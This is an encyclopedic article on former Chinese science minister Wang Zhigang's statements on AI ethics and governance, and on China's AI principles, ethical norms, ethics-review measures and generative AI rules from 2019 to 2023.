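# Wang Zhigang's public statements on responsible AI and AI ethics governance

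## Wang's ministry and his first calls for AI governance, 2018 to 2022

Wang Zhigang (born 1957) is a Chinese information engineer who headed China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) from March 2018 to October 2023. During those years, an expert committee under the ministry issued the country's first national principles for AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, ethical norms and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The same committee later wrote a longer code of AI ethics. Wang spoke about the subject mostly in short remarks at conferences and press events, and much of what he said reaches English readers through news reports that mix his words with the reporters' summaries.

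Wang graduated from Xidian University in 1982, worked for many years as an engineer under the Ministry of Electronics Industry, and from 2003 to 2011 ran China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military electronics group. In 2011 he became vice-minister of science and technology, and in March 2018 he succeeded Wan Gang as minister.

### The ministry and the 2017 AI plan

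MOST plans and funds research. According to *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US government publication, MOST coordinates China's AI strategies and academic research, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology coordinates the fielding and testing of applications. MOST's tasks do not make it a regulator of AI products.

The main strategy the ministry oversees is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. According to *President stresses AI's role in growth* (Yang, Fan and Ouyang, 2019), the plan calls for China to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030 and have core AI industries worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $145 billion). The plan also covers governance. *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* lists its four areas of construction as AI theory and technology, industrial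 competitiveness, innovation and talent, and governance norms with a policy framework. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future* (2019), the legal scholar Karman Lucero took this as a bid to lead in governing AI as well as in building it, but warned that ambitious plans do not always reflect reality.

Wang was minister-designate when he announced a Strategic Advisory Committee at the plan's kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017. Its 27 members, mostly academics, were to advise on "major deployments" in AI. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* also records a promotion office, set up at the same meeting, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. Both bodies existed to carry out a development programme.

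The research ministry came to write ethics texts partly because governance norms were one of the plan's goals. In March 2018, in his last weeks as minister, Wan Gang promised work on laws and regulations for the ethical, privacy and national security problems that AI raises, according to SHINE's *New Generation of AI*. The ministry also had a general ethics campaign under way when it turned to AI, after a scandal in another field. In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, claimed to have created the first gene-edited babies, and investigators reported in January that he had forged ethics papers. Later that month MOST and the Ministry of Finance urged scientists and institutions to strengthen ethics and set up committees to oversee it, according to China Services Info's *Draft laws for ethical science handed up*.

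The official Chinese term for that wider subject is "science and technology ethics" (*keji lunli*), which means ethical rules for research and technology in general, including AI. Two other terms recur in the Chinese texts. "Responsible AI", which appears in the subtitle of the 2019 principles, means AI developed within ethical and safety limits. "Safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) is the standard phrase for acceptable AI. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase covers both accidental failures and attacks.

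### Remarks at the National People's Congress, March 2019

Wang raised AI governance twice within four days during the March 2019 session of the National People's Congress, China's parliament. He first did so on 8 March in the ministers' corridor, where ministers make short televised appearances before the press. He told reporters that scientists had studied AI for more than 60 years, but people now worried about its effect on privacy and other social issues. He said AI was no longer only a laboratory matter and "has entered society", as *Expanded intl cooperation on AI research coming* (Zhang, 2019) translates his words. He added that AI was developing faster than law, ethics and public governance.

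Wang's remedy was for China to keep developing AI, because the technology closely affects people's livelihoods, and to work with other countries to get the most benefit and the least harm from it. He named basic algorithms, models, chips and systems as fields for joint research. He also promised more research towards new laws and regulations, along with international cooperation on ethical problems. In *Chinese science minister warns scientists*, Chen reported for the *South China Morning Post* that Wang also addressed the recent gene-editing affair in the same appearance, condemning such practices and saying that the ministry had a "clear position" on ethics.

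Four days before Wang spoke of new laws, the parliament's spokesman, Zhang Yesui, told reporters on 4 March that the uncertain effects of AI might bring new challenges to society and that China planned to legislate on its development. A Chinese popular-science newspaper carried the statement in a round-up beside Chen's *科技金融是壮大我国数字经济的重要力量* (2019), an article on financial technology.

On 11 March Wang held a press conference with his vice-minister, Li Meng, and three department heads. Xinhua's *Ministry of Science and Technology holds press conference* (2019) gives its theme as "making China a country of innovators". Wang's main message, reported in China Daily's *China to unleash the power of innovation* (2019), was that China would join the ranks of innovative countries in 2020 and had to put science and technology at the core of its modernization.

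In that message he called technology "a double-edged sword", a phrase he would use again. His example from AI was biometric identification, which recognizes people by their faces or other bodily features. He described it as a step forward in the use of digital tools that also raises privacy concerns. China Daily reports that he also cited gene editing, and that he asked scientists to weigh morality, social responsibility and law both in doing research and in applying the results. In these remarks Wang placed the ethical duty on individual scientists and engineers, and he named no procedure for checking whether they had met it.

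In its coverage that day, the state broadcaster CGTN put "too aggressive" in quotation marks in a headline about the pace of AI development. The article itself, *Tech minister* (Xia, 2019), uses those words only to paraphrase Wang. The direct quotation next to the paraphrase is milder, saying that China's AI development is ahead of moral and legal progress, in China and in the world. That matches what Wang had said on 8 March, when he also promised that development would continue. Apart from the headline, the reports do not support the view that he called for a slowdown.

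### The Tianjin speech of 16 May 2019

Two months later Wang gave a keynote at the third World Intelligence Congress, an annual AI event in Tianjin that his ministry helps organize. More than 1,400 people from over 40 countries and regions attended. President Xi Jinping had sent a letter calling AI a driving force for technological development and industrial upgrading.

Wang began from the same premise, that the world was going through a new scientific revolution and industrial transformation. He said many believed AI to be "the strategic base for leading it", as quoted in Zheng's *World Intelligence Congress in N. China showcases latest trends* (2019). He then urged the audience to take a "rational attitude and cautiously positive view" of the wave of AI development. Xinhua's *Major AI event highlights opportunities, tech governance* (2019) reports that he saw potential challenges in social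 ethics and social governance, but gives no examples. Wang wanted AI to expand, and was telling researchers and companies to view that expansion positively but with caution.

The practical part of the speech, as Yang and colleagues summarized it for *China Daily*, was about growth. Wang called for breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core technologies and a wider range of applications. He also wanted AI deeply integrated with other industries to support the real economy and improve people's livelihoods.

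*China Daily* and Xinhua both quote Wang directly on international cooperation, but their wording differs. *China Daily* quotes him as saying that "we need to strengthen international cooperation in AI governance", and he lists laws and regulations, ethical norms and international rules. Xinhua quotes him as saying that China "will enhance" such cooperation to deal with common challenges, and the list includes laws, regulations and international rules but not ethical norms. These are probably two translations of one Chinese sentence, each shortened differently. In both versions, Wang wants cooperation to extend from research to rules, but he does not say which international rules he has in mind or where states should negotiate them.

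The reports also disagree about what he promised at home. *China Daily* reported that China was drafting "regulations and standards" for AI and would publish them soon. Xinhua reported that a committee set up by MOST was drafting a governance code, also for release soon. Regulations are binding, and compliance with technical standards can be tested, but a code may be neither binding nor testable. A month later, the committee published a page or two of voluntary principles. Xinhua's description fits them much better, though even "code" suggests something more detailed.

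### The committee and its eight principles

On 17 June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee published the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled *Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who also sat on the 2017 advisory committee, chaired the expert committee. New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) lists seven members, five from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one from the retailer JD.com and one from the computer-vision firm Megvii. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the expert committee's first meeting.

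*China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) dates the committee's founding to February 2019, but Xinhua's report on the Tianjin speech dates it to March, as does New America, which cites Xue Lan himself. March is better supported. The February date may come from a work conference that the AI plan's promotion office held on 15 February, but CSET, which records that conference, does not connect the committee with it.

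The committee opens the principles by saying it seeks to promote the "healthy development" of AI, coordinate development with governance, and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. It then says that all parties involved in AI development "should" follow eight principles.

Under the first principle, harmony and friendliness, AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and respect human rights, and nobody should abuse it. Zeng Yi, a committee member, told CGTN that many companies spoke of human-centred AI, while China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology. Under the second, fairness and justice, developers should eliminate bias and discrimination at each stage from data collection to application. The third, inclusivity and sharing, covers environmental protection, the upgrading of all industries, smaller gaps between regions, help for disadvantaged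 groups, and open competition without data or platform monopolies. The fourth, respect for privacy, would give individuals a right to know and to choose, limit the collection and use of their data, and let them withdraw consent.

The fifth principle is safety and controllability. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translates its title as "Secure/safe and controllable", because *anquan* covers both security and safety. Under this principle, AI systems should keep improving in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and should gradually become auditable, traceable and open to supervision, so that people can trust them. Developers should also make AI more robust and build up the capacity to assess and control its safety. DigiChina's translation of this last requirement includes "tamper-resistance", but the term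 in the Chinese text of the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) is *kang ganrao xing*, resistance to interference. The Chinese term is somewhat wider, because noise or a faulty sensor can interfere with a system without anyone tampering.

The clause names properties that safety engineers would recognize, but it sets no required level for any of them. The words "continuously" and "gradually" require progress but no particular result, so a developer could hardly breach the clause. The committee also does not define controllability or say whether an operator must be able to stop a system at any moment, or whether control belongs to the operator, the developer or the state.

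Under the sixth principle, shared responsibility, developers and users should obey laws, ethics and standards. The principle also calls for an accountability mechanism that makes clear who is responsible for what, and for telling people about possible risks.

The seventh principle is open collaboration. Within China, government departments, research institutes, companies, social organizations and the public should coordinate their work on AI. Internationally, China should enter into dialogue and help form a broad consensus on a framework, standards and norms for AI governance, with "full respect for each country's principles and practices for AI governance". Under this condition, each government could join the consensus and keep its own rules, which makes agreement easier to reach but limits what the agreement could require. The press versions of Wang's speech do not include this condition.

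The eighth principle, agile governance, addresses Wang's complaint in March that technology was outrunning law and ethics. It says that those who govern AI should promote innovation and orderly development while finding and resolving risks promptly. They should also keep improving their technical tools and management, and apply the principles over the whole life cycle of a product or service. The last sentence calls for continued work to study and anticipate the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. (The Chinese word is *renlei*, humankind; DigiChina's translation has "society".) This was an early official acknowledgement that later systems might pose risks of their own. The committee did not say what to do if that research found a serious danger, or set any condition under which development should pause.

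Several points from Wang's Tianjin speech recur in the document. His call for cooperation on laws, norms and international rules corresponds to open collaboration, and his wish to integrate AI with other industries reappears in the clause on upgrading under inclusivity and sharing. His "cautiously positive view" more loosely resembles the pairing of innovation with risk control under agile governance. The document has no counterpart to his push for breakthroughs in core technology. The committee also wrote at length about bias, accountability and controllability, but the three reports of his speech don't attribute remarks on any of these to him.

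Wang may have been previewing the committee's work, since it was already drafting the principles when he spoke, and both he and its members were drawing on the 2017 plan. The overlap therefore does not show that he wrote them. The principles were not law, although his ministry sponsored them. They name no enforcing agency, contain no penalty and give nobody a right to complain. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) fairly described them as a framework for scientists and lawmakers, since lawmakers could choose whether to adopt them.

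Several similar documents had already appeared. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its own principles on 28 May, and an industry alliance published a draft pledge of self-discipline three days later. Unlike these, the June document had a national committee and the ministry behind it.

### From the principles to 2022

The ministry soon presented the principles as a national position. At a Beijing AI conference on 31 October 2019, Li Meng said they showed China's basic attitude towards developing responsible AI. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) places the remark in a list of the ministry's achievements under the 2017 development plan, alongside 15 open innovation platforms run with leading AI companies and pilot zones in six cities.

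No dated report has come to light of Wang speaking about AI at either the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai or the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, two other large technology events of the period. In a letter to the 2018 Shanghai conference, Xi called for nations to cooperate on AI questions of law, security, employment, ethics and governance, China Daily (2018) reported. The leadership was therefore already calling for cooperation before Wang took up the theme in his Tianjin speech. For the 2021 Zhongguancun Forum, China Daily (2021) quoted Li Meng, who spoke about international cooperation in science and technology generally.

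In September 2021 the committee issued a set of ethical norms. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) describes them as meant to refine and implement the 2019 principles. China Daily reported that Wang returned to the eight principles in March 2023, when reporters asked him about ChatGPT.

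## His remarks on ChatGPT and generative AI in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 reporters were asking Wang about it. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write by training on enormous amounts of text. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Bloomberg's *China Prepares to Police AI as ChatGPT Frenzy Spreads* (2023) cites reports that regulators had forced Chinese apps and websites to stop routing users to it. Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese companies were preparing their own products and wanted to know how strictly the government would treat them.

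### The press conference of 24 February

Wang first spoke publicly about ChatGPT on 24 February 2023, according to Pandaily's *Science and Technology Minister in China Talks about ChatGPT*. A Reuters reporter raised the subject at a press conference of the State Council Information Office, the cabinet's press office. The fullest English version of the replies is in *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, from the newsletter Pekingnology. It has a long answer from Chen Jiachang, who headed the ministry's department for high and new technology, and a short addition from Wang.

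Chen Jiachang mostly surveyed China's achievements in AI, but he also said ChatGPT showed that large language models had acquired certain features of general AI, which can handle many kinds of task instead of one. He then listed 18 national pilot zones, open platforms run with leading companies, and diagnostic systems for more than 3,000 common diseases in over 27,000 community medical institutions. He also counted the Governance Principles of 2019 and the later Ethical Norms among the government's achievements. He ended with four tasks for the ministry: an open system of innovation, deeper integration of AI into the economy and society, a governance system to keep AI secure and controllable, and open cooperation.

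Bloomberg attributes the language about "safe and controllable" AI to ministry "officials". Pekingnology's translation attributes it only to Chen Jiachang, and none of the English accounts reports Wang using it that day.

Wang divided the reporter's question into how to view ChatGPT and how to respond to it ethically. He said the problem was how to promote development while strengthening ethical norms, since technology is a double-edged sword. He described ChatGPT as a large model that used big data, powerful algorithms and a great deal of computing power, and said it had made some advances in handling natural language. On ethics, he said China had taken "corresponding measures" for any new technology, including AI, so that technology would bring benefit and do no harm.

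Wang used the double-edged sword metaphor, as he had in 2019, while summarizing the reporter's question, but he did not describe the harms it implied. Stephen Chen noted in *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance*, written for the *South China Morning Post*, that the minister did not elaborate on the government's concerns or the concrete measures it had adopted. Those measures were most likely the two documents that Chen Jiachang had just named, but Wang did not refer to them. Stephen Chen also presents "how to strengthen ethical regulation" as one of the government's major concerns. In Pekingnology's fuller text, the corresponding words are part of Wang's paraphrase of the reporter's question, so they are weaker evidence of official worry than the newspaper's version suggests.

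The translations disagree about whether the measures already existed. Pekingnology, Stephen Chen and Pandaily all translate Wang as saying that China has taken them. Bloomberg quotes him as saying that, after a new technology emerges, "our country will introduce relevant measures", and its story opened by reporting that China would introduce rules for AI across many industries. Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, so a remark about what China does whenever a new technology appears could easily have become a promise in English. This explanation is likely because the other three translations agree.

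Bloomberg also reports Wang as saying that Chinese regulations would take time to draw up, and quotes him as saying that the measures "will come after we understand the technology". Pekingnology's translation contains nothing like this. Either Wang said more than Pekingnology printed, or Bloomberg's reporters heard the same few sentences differently. If the quotation is accurate, it is his only remark from 2023 about the timing of regulation. China issued rules on generative AI later that year.

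Another disputed remark concerns how strict limits should be. Taipei Times and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023) both reported that Wang had mentioned the ethics of such tools and had said they "should not be limited too much", so that developers could make effective progress with them. Both also reported his caution that all technological achievements have "two sides". Their wording is almost identical, which suggests a shared agency story, probably from Reuters, whose reporter had asked the question.

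Only "two sides" is in quotation marks in those stories. The rest is a reporter's paraphrase, and Pekingnology's translation has no sentence like it. The closest match is Wang's phrase about promoting development while strengthening ethical norms, which a reporter working quickly could have condensed into a call for light limits. But the translation also lacks the Bloomberg quotation, which is a reason to doubt that it is complete, so the missing sentence does not prove that Wang never said it. Only the official Chinese transcript could settle this. Until someone checks it, nobody should quote the phrase as Wang's own words, although if he did say it, it would be his clearest statement in favour of restraint by regulators.

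Investors took the briefing as encouragement. Bloomberg reported that Chinese AI shares rallied afterwards, with the chipmaker Cambricon up 7.3% and the security company 360 up by as much as 7%. Its reporters suggested that new rules might be used to keep chatbots within the Communist Party's censorship, but that clearer rules could also help companies such as Baidu. Wang is not on record as saying anything that day about what chatbots may tell their users.

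### The ministers' corridor on 5 March

Nine days later, Wang appeared in the ministers' corridor on the opening day of the new parliament. It was his fifth appearance there since 2018, according to Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023). He talked about basic research, for which he wanted an environment that tolerates failure, about making companies the main force in innovation, and about AI. On AI, he was asked how he saw the ChatGPT phenomenon.

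This time he explained the technology more fully. He said that researchers had studied natural language processing and understanding for many years, and that ChatGPT attracted attention because, as a large model, it effectively combined big data with strong computing power and algorithms. *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (Global Times, 2023) has the most complete English account of the comparisons that followed. Wang said that everyone can make an engine but the quality differs, and that every footballer dribbles and shoots but matching Lionel Messi is hard.

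In both comparisons, Wang's point was that OpenAI had executed well on methods that others also knew. He attributed its advantage to speed. In a clip translated for CCTV+'s *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023), he said that an AI can hold a conversation through slow calculation, but doing it in real time, with good quality, is hard. In this explanation, he treated ChatGPT purely as an engineering achievement and did not discuss the accuracy of its answers or its makers' control over what it writes.

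Wang then conceded that China was behind. The strength of the concession depends on the version:

- CCTV+ has him saying that it "may still take some time to reach the level of OpenAI".
- Global Times and Pandaily write that a lot of work remains.
- Science and Technology Daily uses the idiom *shi mu yi dai*, literally "wipe one's eyes and wait", which South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023) renders as "wait and see".

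The idiom usually expresses expectation, while the English phrase can sound doubtful. The *South China Morning Post* made the remarks sound more pessimistic by applying "difficult to achieve" to ChatGPT-like AI as a whole in its headline. In the article, Wang uses those words only about delivering results in real time. In every version, though, Wang, whose job as minister was to plan Chinese research, admitted on live television that an American company was ahead.

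Straight after this, Wang said he hoped Chinese and foreign companies would produce more good results in AI, and that people must also pay attention to the ethics of science and technology. China Daily's bilingual page *Minister calls on scientists for responsible use of AI* (2023) prints the Chinese sentence, which ends with *qu li bi hai*, a set phrase meaning to pursue the benefits and avoid the harms. Stephen Chen's February translation, "secure advantages and avoid disadvantages", is probably of the same phrase.

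The English versions also omit the word "how" from the Chinese sentence. Wang asked his listeners to pay attention to *how* to regulate ethics (*zenmeyang guifan keji lunli*), which is closer to naming an unsolved problem than to setting a requirement, and he offered no solution. The *South China Morning Post* summarized the passage as a warning that companies need to be mindful of ethics, which is firmer than the quoted Chinese.

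The ministry had recently launched several projects to demonstrate AI applications, and Wang gave the smart port (also translated as "smart dock" or "smart wharf") as an example. He said the projects were meant to let practical settings and users' needs drive AI forward, alongside research. He hoped that Chinese work would contribute to the country's economy and society and to "the development of AI systems for all mankind".

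News outlets emphasized different parts of these few minutes of remarks. *Minister calls for ethical AI development* (Zhang, 2023) led with ethics, while the *South China Morning Post* and Global Times led with the gap between China and OpenAI. Xinhua's *China to better use AI to serve socio-economic development* (2023) is almost entirely about applications and mentions ethics only in its closing line. The CCTV+ clips are the best guide to how much he said about each topic because they are continuous stretches of his speech, although the broadcaster chose them. One of the ten sentences in the English translation is about ethics.

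### Whether China was first

In his article of 5 March, Zhang also reported Wang as saying that China was "the first country" to propose an eight-item principle on AI governance, meaning the Governance Principles of June 2019. The 6 March version, *Minister calls on scientists for responsible use of AI* (Zhang, 2023), omits the claim that China was first and says only that it proposed the principles in 2019, again attributing the statement to Wang. The newspaper gave no reason for the change.

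Science and Technology Daily writes that China *shouxian tichu* ("first put forward") the eight principles, and so does the Chinese half of China Daily's bilingual page, although the English sentence beside it has only "proposed". *Shouxian* can mean "before anyone else", as in Zhang's first version, or "first of all", as at the start of a list. Science and Technology Daily does place the phrase in a list of steps that the ministry had taken, and the next sentence begins with "in addition" and turns to the smart ports. Both Chinese texts paraphrase Wang here, so they cannot show which sense he intended, but "before anyone else" is the more natural reading because "China" is the subject of the verb.

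Read that way, the claim is true only in the trivial sense that nobody had issued these eight principles before. China was not the first country with principles for AI governance, because Japan's government adopted seven principles for human-centred AI in March 2019. Two bodies that are not countries also preceded China. An expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI on 8 April, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles on 22 May. The Chinese committee published its principles on 17 June.

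Wang cited the document's eight principles as something China had accomplished, listing them between research projects and smart ports. He did not say what they required of a company building a chatbot, or whether ChatGPT would meet them.

### The World Intelligence Congress on 18 May

In May Wang returned to the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, where he had called for cooperation on AI governance four years earlier. The main announcement in his opening speech was that China would build several regional AI "highlands", places meant to lead the country in the field, along with related technology platforms. Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that he did not elaborate on the plan. According to Global Times' *China to push AI-enabled economic, social development* (2023), the aim was for companies to lead in bringing together industry, research and application.

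Asia News Network's *China plans 18 AI hubs to spur socioeconomic development* (2023) quotes Wang on the reasons for the plan. He said China considered AI "an important means of enhancing productivity, upgrading industries and improving people's well-being", and that the country had supported 18 pilot areas and 32 innovation platforms. The article's title wrongly presents the 18 existing areas as the planned hubs. Chen Jiachang had already counted 18 pilot zones in February, and the article mentions only "a batch" of new hubs, without giving a number.

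According to data released at the event, China's core AI industry had reached more than 500 billion yuan (about $71 billion), half of the 2017 plan's goal for 2030. The same data showed that China had over 4,200 major AI enterprises, about 16% of the world total, and ranked first in AI patent applications by 2022.

Wang also listed problems, at greater length than in any earlier remarks on record. China Daily divides them into technical challenges and social concerns. The vocabulary for the technical challenges covers biases in the underlying algorithms, a shortage of high-quality data and the need to make models more efficient, while the social concerns are personal privacy, public safety, education and employment. China Daily attributes the list to Wang but paraphrases it, so the order, the grouping and terms such as "public safety" may not be his. It then quotes him directly on what is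 "crucial" for countries.

Two of the three technical items, scarce data and inefficient models, are obstacles to development rather than dangers, and a minister who wanted only faster progress would have listed them too. The third, bias, can lead a system to treat people unfairly, but the paraphrase does not make clear whether Wang meant unfairness or only inaccuracy. The social concerns are closer to what people usually mean by the risks of AI. Privacy had been his example since 2019, while education and employment were new concerns in a year when students and office workers had begun to use chatbots. The report includes no remedy for any of these concerns.

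### The three occasions compared

Wang's basic position did not change between February and May. He paired benefit with harm each time, calling AI a double-edged sword in February, using the phrase *qu li bi hai* in March and, by Jiang's account, returning to the double-edged sword in May. He also gave details about development each time, naming ports, platforms, pilot areas and highlands, but mentioned ethics only in general terms. In 2019 he had told reporters that AI was developing faster than the law and promised research towards new legislation. Although AI had just made its most visible advance, the accounts of 2023 contain neither the complaint nor the promise, apart from the uncertain Bloomberg quotation.

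The main addition in May was the list of problems. It may reflect the occasion more than a change in Wang's views, since a prepared speech often has more room for a list than a reply to a reporter. Wang stayed in office until October and may have spoken about AI again at the Zhongguancun Forum in late May or at the Shanghai conference in July.

In the reports of all three occasions, Wang does not mention false answers, which the *South China Morning Post* raised in covering his March remarks, or the political content of chatbots, which foreign reporters took to be the government's chief worry. Nor do the reports show him mentioning that people might lose control of advanced AI systems. His ministry had grounds to raise this risk, since the Governance Principles had called for study of the risks of more advanced AI, and Chen Jiachang had said beside him in February that language models already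 showed features of general AI. Press reports of short statements cannot prove that Wang never raised the subject, but it was evidently not part of his standard message. In September 2026, by contrast, an official of China's central cyberspace office publicly listed "extreme loss of control" among the main risks of AI, according to CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

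## The rules behind the statements, 2021 to 2026

When Wang told reporters in February 2023 that China had taken ethics measures, the government had already published four texts on the subject. The eight Governance Principles of 2019 and the Ethical Norms of 2021 were voluntary. Central opinions from March 2022 contained instructions for officials and research institutions, and a position paper from November 2022 was written for other governments. China also had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images, audio and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led both sets of rules, and MOST was not among the agencies that issued them.

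### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

The expert committee behind the Governance Principles released the Norms on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancum Forum in Beijing. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, said in an interview on Tsinghua University's website that the forum was China's best-known event on technological innovation, so a release there would reach the most people. Xue called innovation and governance two wheels that drive AI forward together. He warned that if developers ignored small problems, these could build up until society rejected the technology. Like Xue, Wang usually presented ethics as a way to protect development.

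The Chinese government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) apply to individuals, companies and other organizations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. "Management" includes making policy, writing laws and standards, and supervising others, so the Norms apply to officials as well as engineers. Under Article 7, for example, those who manage AI should define the limits of their powers and must not infringe people's rights.

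Everyone in these groups should meet six basic requirements: improve human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, accept responsibility, and learn about AI ethics. The last requirement includes neither underestimating nor exaggerating ethical risks, which resembles the "cautiously positive view" Wang recommended in Tianjin in 2019.

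The Norms' requirement on control is more definite than anything in the Governance Principles. People have the right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or suspend an AI system's operation at any time. The committee did not specify whether the right to suspend a system belongs to the user, the operator or the state. One English translation calls for "meaningful human control", a stricter-sounding phrase used in debates on autonomous weapons. The Chinese text on the Ministry of Science and Technology's website has no word for "meaningful" and requires only that AI always remain under human control.

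Some of the 18 specific requirements are more demanding than others. Article 12, on transparency and auditing, keeps the open-ended wording of the Governance Principles. Under Article 17, suppliers should monitor their systems, prepare emergency and compensation plans, and be ready to help the relevant bodies intervene in a system.

Article 16, on users' rights, is specific enough to check a product against. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot would have to tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI, state what the chatbot can and cannot do, respect their right to consent and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode. If the company instead hid the exit behind several menus, it would face no consequence under the Norms. The committee interprets the text and guides its implementation, but the Norms give it no power to inspect the company, fine it or hear a complaint. The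 translators' note to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) also says that the document specifies no means of enforcement and no punishment. The company would face legal consequences only if its conduct also broke another rule, such as the law on personal information.

### The central opinions and the position paper

The *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* came out in March 2022 from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. The *Opinions* carried far more authority than an expert committee's code because every region and department was ordered to implement them. They cover all research and list AI, life science and medicine as key areas. Their first requirement, "ethics first", is that institutions build ethics into research from the start and concentrate on prevention.

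The opinions made MOST responsible for the daily work of the secretariat of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which coordinates the system. Under the opinions, an overseeing department, funder or employer could impose sanctions, depending on the case, by stopping a project, recovering its funding, or temporarily barring the person responsible from government-funded research. The leadership also promised to study legislation on AI ethics during the 2021–2025 plan period and to turn important ethics norms into laws and regulations. In 2019, Wang had promised research towards new AI laws, and the opinions set a period for that work.

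China presented the same ideas abroad in the position paper. Li Song, its disarmament ambassador, introduced the paper in Geneva on 16 November 2022 at a meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. He told the delegates that AI should be "safe, reliable, controllable", according to Xinhua (2022).

Much of the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), including its list of five qualities that good data should have, comes from the Ethical Norms. The main change is that the Norms ask developers to discipline themselves, while the paper calls on governments to require this of them and to make them avoid the premature use of technologies with potentially serious consequences. The paper created no obligation for any state, and it repeated the condition from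 2019 that cooperation should respect each country's own principles and practices.

### Ethics review from 2023

In April 2023, two months after Wang's assurance, MOST published draft measures that turned the opinions into a procedure. Ten bodies, including the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, signed the final version on 7 September, while Wang was still minister. They published it on 8 October, and it took effect on 1 December. The measures were meant to supply specific rules that an organization could apply. Gu, You, Zheng and colleagues (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, described the earlier ethics documents as mostly broad guidance with few such rules.

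*科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) requires an ethics review for research that involves human participants, their personal data or laboratory animals. It also requires one for research that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An organization working on AI must set up its own review committee if its research involves an ethically sensitive area. Other organizations may set one up if they need it, and those without a suitable committee must commission an outside committee to do the review.

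A committee has at least seven members, including specialists in ethics or law and people from outside the organization. For work on algorithms, it checks whether the design follows principles such as fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability. It normally decides within 30 days, and approval requires a two-thirds vote of the members present. It checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

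Riskier projects need a second review by outside experts. Three of the seven types on the list concern AI:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithmic models, applications and systems able to mobilize public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

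For these, the provincial authority or the responsible ministry convenes at least five experts, none of whom may sit on the committee that did the first review. Two-thirds of them must agree, and later checks take place every six months. The second type could include a large public chatbot, although the list does not mention chatbots or language models. Organizations can skip the expert review where the state already requires administrative approval that covers ethics.

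MOST had a leading part in this system, coordinating supervision across the country, publishing the list, running the national register of committees and interpreting the measures. An organization that starts a project without the required approval faces punishment under other laws, since the measures set no fines.

### The generative AI rules of July 2023

The CAC approved China's rules for generative AI on 23 May 2023, five days after Wang's speech at the World Intelligence Congress. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023), six other central bodies, including MOST, issued the final version with the CAC on 10 July. The signature block of the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), lists Wang as minister, so he shared formal responsibility for the rules, although the CAC had led the work.

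The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and institutes that develop a system without offering it to the public. Ethics review would apply to that development work. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination and use lawfully sourced training data. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report it. A service able to influence public opinion or mobilize society also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the authorities. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the measures as aimed particularly at content safety and security, a subject missing from Wang's reported remarks.

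Under the generative AI rules, a user of the customer-service chatbot may complain to the authorities, who may inspect the service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithm. They can punish the provider under existing laws or, if those laws have no suitable provision, issue a warning and order a correction. If the provider refuses, they can suspend the service. But the rules do not include the duty in Article 16 of the voluntary Norms to offer users an easy way out of the AI mode, so a company that hid the exit would break the Norms but could still comply with the rules.

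The final rules were milder than the April 2023 draft. According to the Library of Congress, regulators dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and a requirement to ask users to register their real identities. The changes fit the preference for light limits that Dawn attributed to Wang, but no available source connects them to him or his ministry.

### After Wang's removal

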